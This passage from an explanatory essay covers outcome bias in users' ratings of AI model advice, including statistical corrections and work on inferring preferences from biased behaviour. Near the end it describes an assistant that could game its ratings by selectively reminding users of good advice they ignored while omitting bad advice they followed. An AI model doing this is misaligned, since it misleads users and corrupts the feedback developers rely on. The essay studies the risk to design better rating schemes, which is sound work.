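Almost no novice succeeds with the poor advice, so the users who do succeed with it are mostly experts who rate generously. A developer who looked only at successful users would conclude that the poor advice was better, because the advice affects which users succeed and are therefore included in the comparison.

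It is safer to adjust for things the response could not have changed, such as the user's experience, the difficulty of the task or a fall in share prices that week. In the programming example, the developer could calculate the thumbs-up share separately for experts and novices, then average the two in the same proportions for each style. Weighting experts and novices equally gives both styles 66%. For the airport routes, the same adjustment would leave the better route ahead. This method still requires that some users of each kind received each style, and it can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as how carefully a person reads.

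Adjusting for what the user did requires the same caution as adjusting for the result, because a clear explanation is one reason people follow good advice. Ratings from people who ignored the advice could be discounted, since their results provide little evidence about it. But if the adjustment treats compliance as purely the user's doing, the assistant gets no credit for explaining the advice clearly.

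### Modelling the rater's bias

A more ambitious approach is to model the bias explicitly and infer the rater's underlying judgement from the labels. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for choices. It models a person moving around a simple grid who may hold false beliefs and overvalue immediate rewards, and it infers their preferences, beliefs and bias together from their moves. If someone gives in to a temptation they would rather have avoided, the model can attribute the choice to impatience rather than to a preference for the result.

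For ratings, the equivalent would be a formula such as:

log-odds of a thumbs-up = quality + b × result

The result is 1 if things went well and 0 if they didn't, and b measures the outcome bias. A developer who knew b could subtract its effect from every label. But b is hard to find, because the labels alone don't distinguish a biased rater from one who wants something else.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore R and always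 produce the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did. A third is that they want the opposite of what we think and are consistently bad at getting it. This third explanation fits the behaviour as well as the sensible one does and is about as simple.

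The same problem arises when a user rates an assistant 6 out of 7 after a success and 4 after a failure. The user may have meant to rate the advice, thought it deserved a 5, and let the result move the rating by a point. Or the user may have meant to report how things went, and done so accurately. More ratings of the same kind would not show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that the observer has to add *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as a mistake. A developer makes such an assumption when deciding whether labels should measure the result or the model's contribution.

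A developer can use known-answer items to estimate b, the effect of the result on the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The developer shows many raters the same advice with all the relevant facts, assigns a good or bad result at random, and stipulates that the result should not matter. If 80% give a thumbs-up after the good result and 40% after the bad one, b is about 1.8.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a similar idea with simulated people on a grid. They trained a neural network to imitate how a biased person plans, using tasks where they knew what the person wanted, and then used the network to infer what the person wanted in new tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the inferences lost more accuracy from this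 than they gained from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course that combines data with what we already know about human biases. A formula with a single number for outcome bias is much closer to this middle course than to a network that must learn a person's whole way of planning.

Their method also assumes that the bias stays the same across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. In the heart case, the outcome affected ratings of physicians more than ratings of patients who had made the same decision. A value of b measured on television purchases may be wrong for medical advice, and a value measured on paid annotators may be wrong for customers who have lost money.

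Even a perfect correction recovers only what raters would have said without the bias. If travellers can tell a good route from a bad one only by whether they caught the plane, removing the influence of catching it will leave good and bad routes with equal ratings. The developer would then do better to train on the arrival times.

### Letting the assistant correct its users

Gurney and colleagues suggest that an agent could recognise when users have misjudged it and perhaps correct them. After a failed mission, the robot might point out that it had correctly reported danger in three buildings that the user entered without protective gear. This gives the user, at the right time, the information needed to rate the robot fairly.

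An assistant that gives these reminders would be arguing for its own rating. If training rewards high ratings, it will favour whichever reminders raise them. The assistant could learn to mention good advice the user ignored and leave out bad advice the user followed, giving a false picture even if each reminder was true. Brownback and Kuhn's agents behaved much like this when they controlled what the principal saw, and 70% of them said afterwards that they had revealed the die because they expected good luck to reduce their punishment.

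The reminders could also take up time that the user would rather spend on the next task, which would be an example of the overjustification Lang and colleagues describe.

A developer can keep most of the benefit by having a fixed program, rather than the assistant, show each user a summary before they rate. The summary would list each recommendation, whether it proved correct and whether the user followed it, in the same format for every user. The robot missions would have been easy to summarise this way because the experimenters knew which buildings were dangerous. For most advice, someone would first have to establish which recommendations were right, and the assistant should not do this itself.
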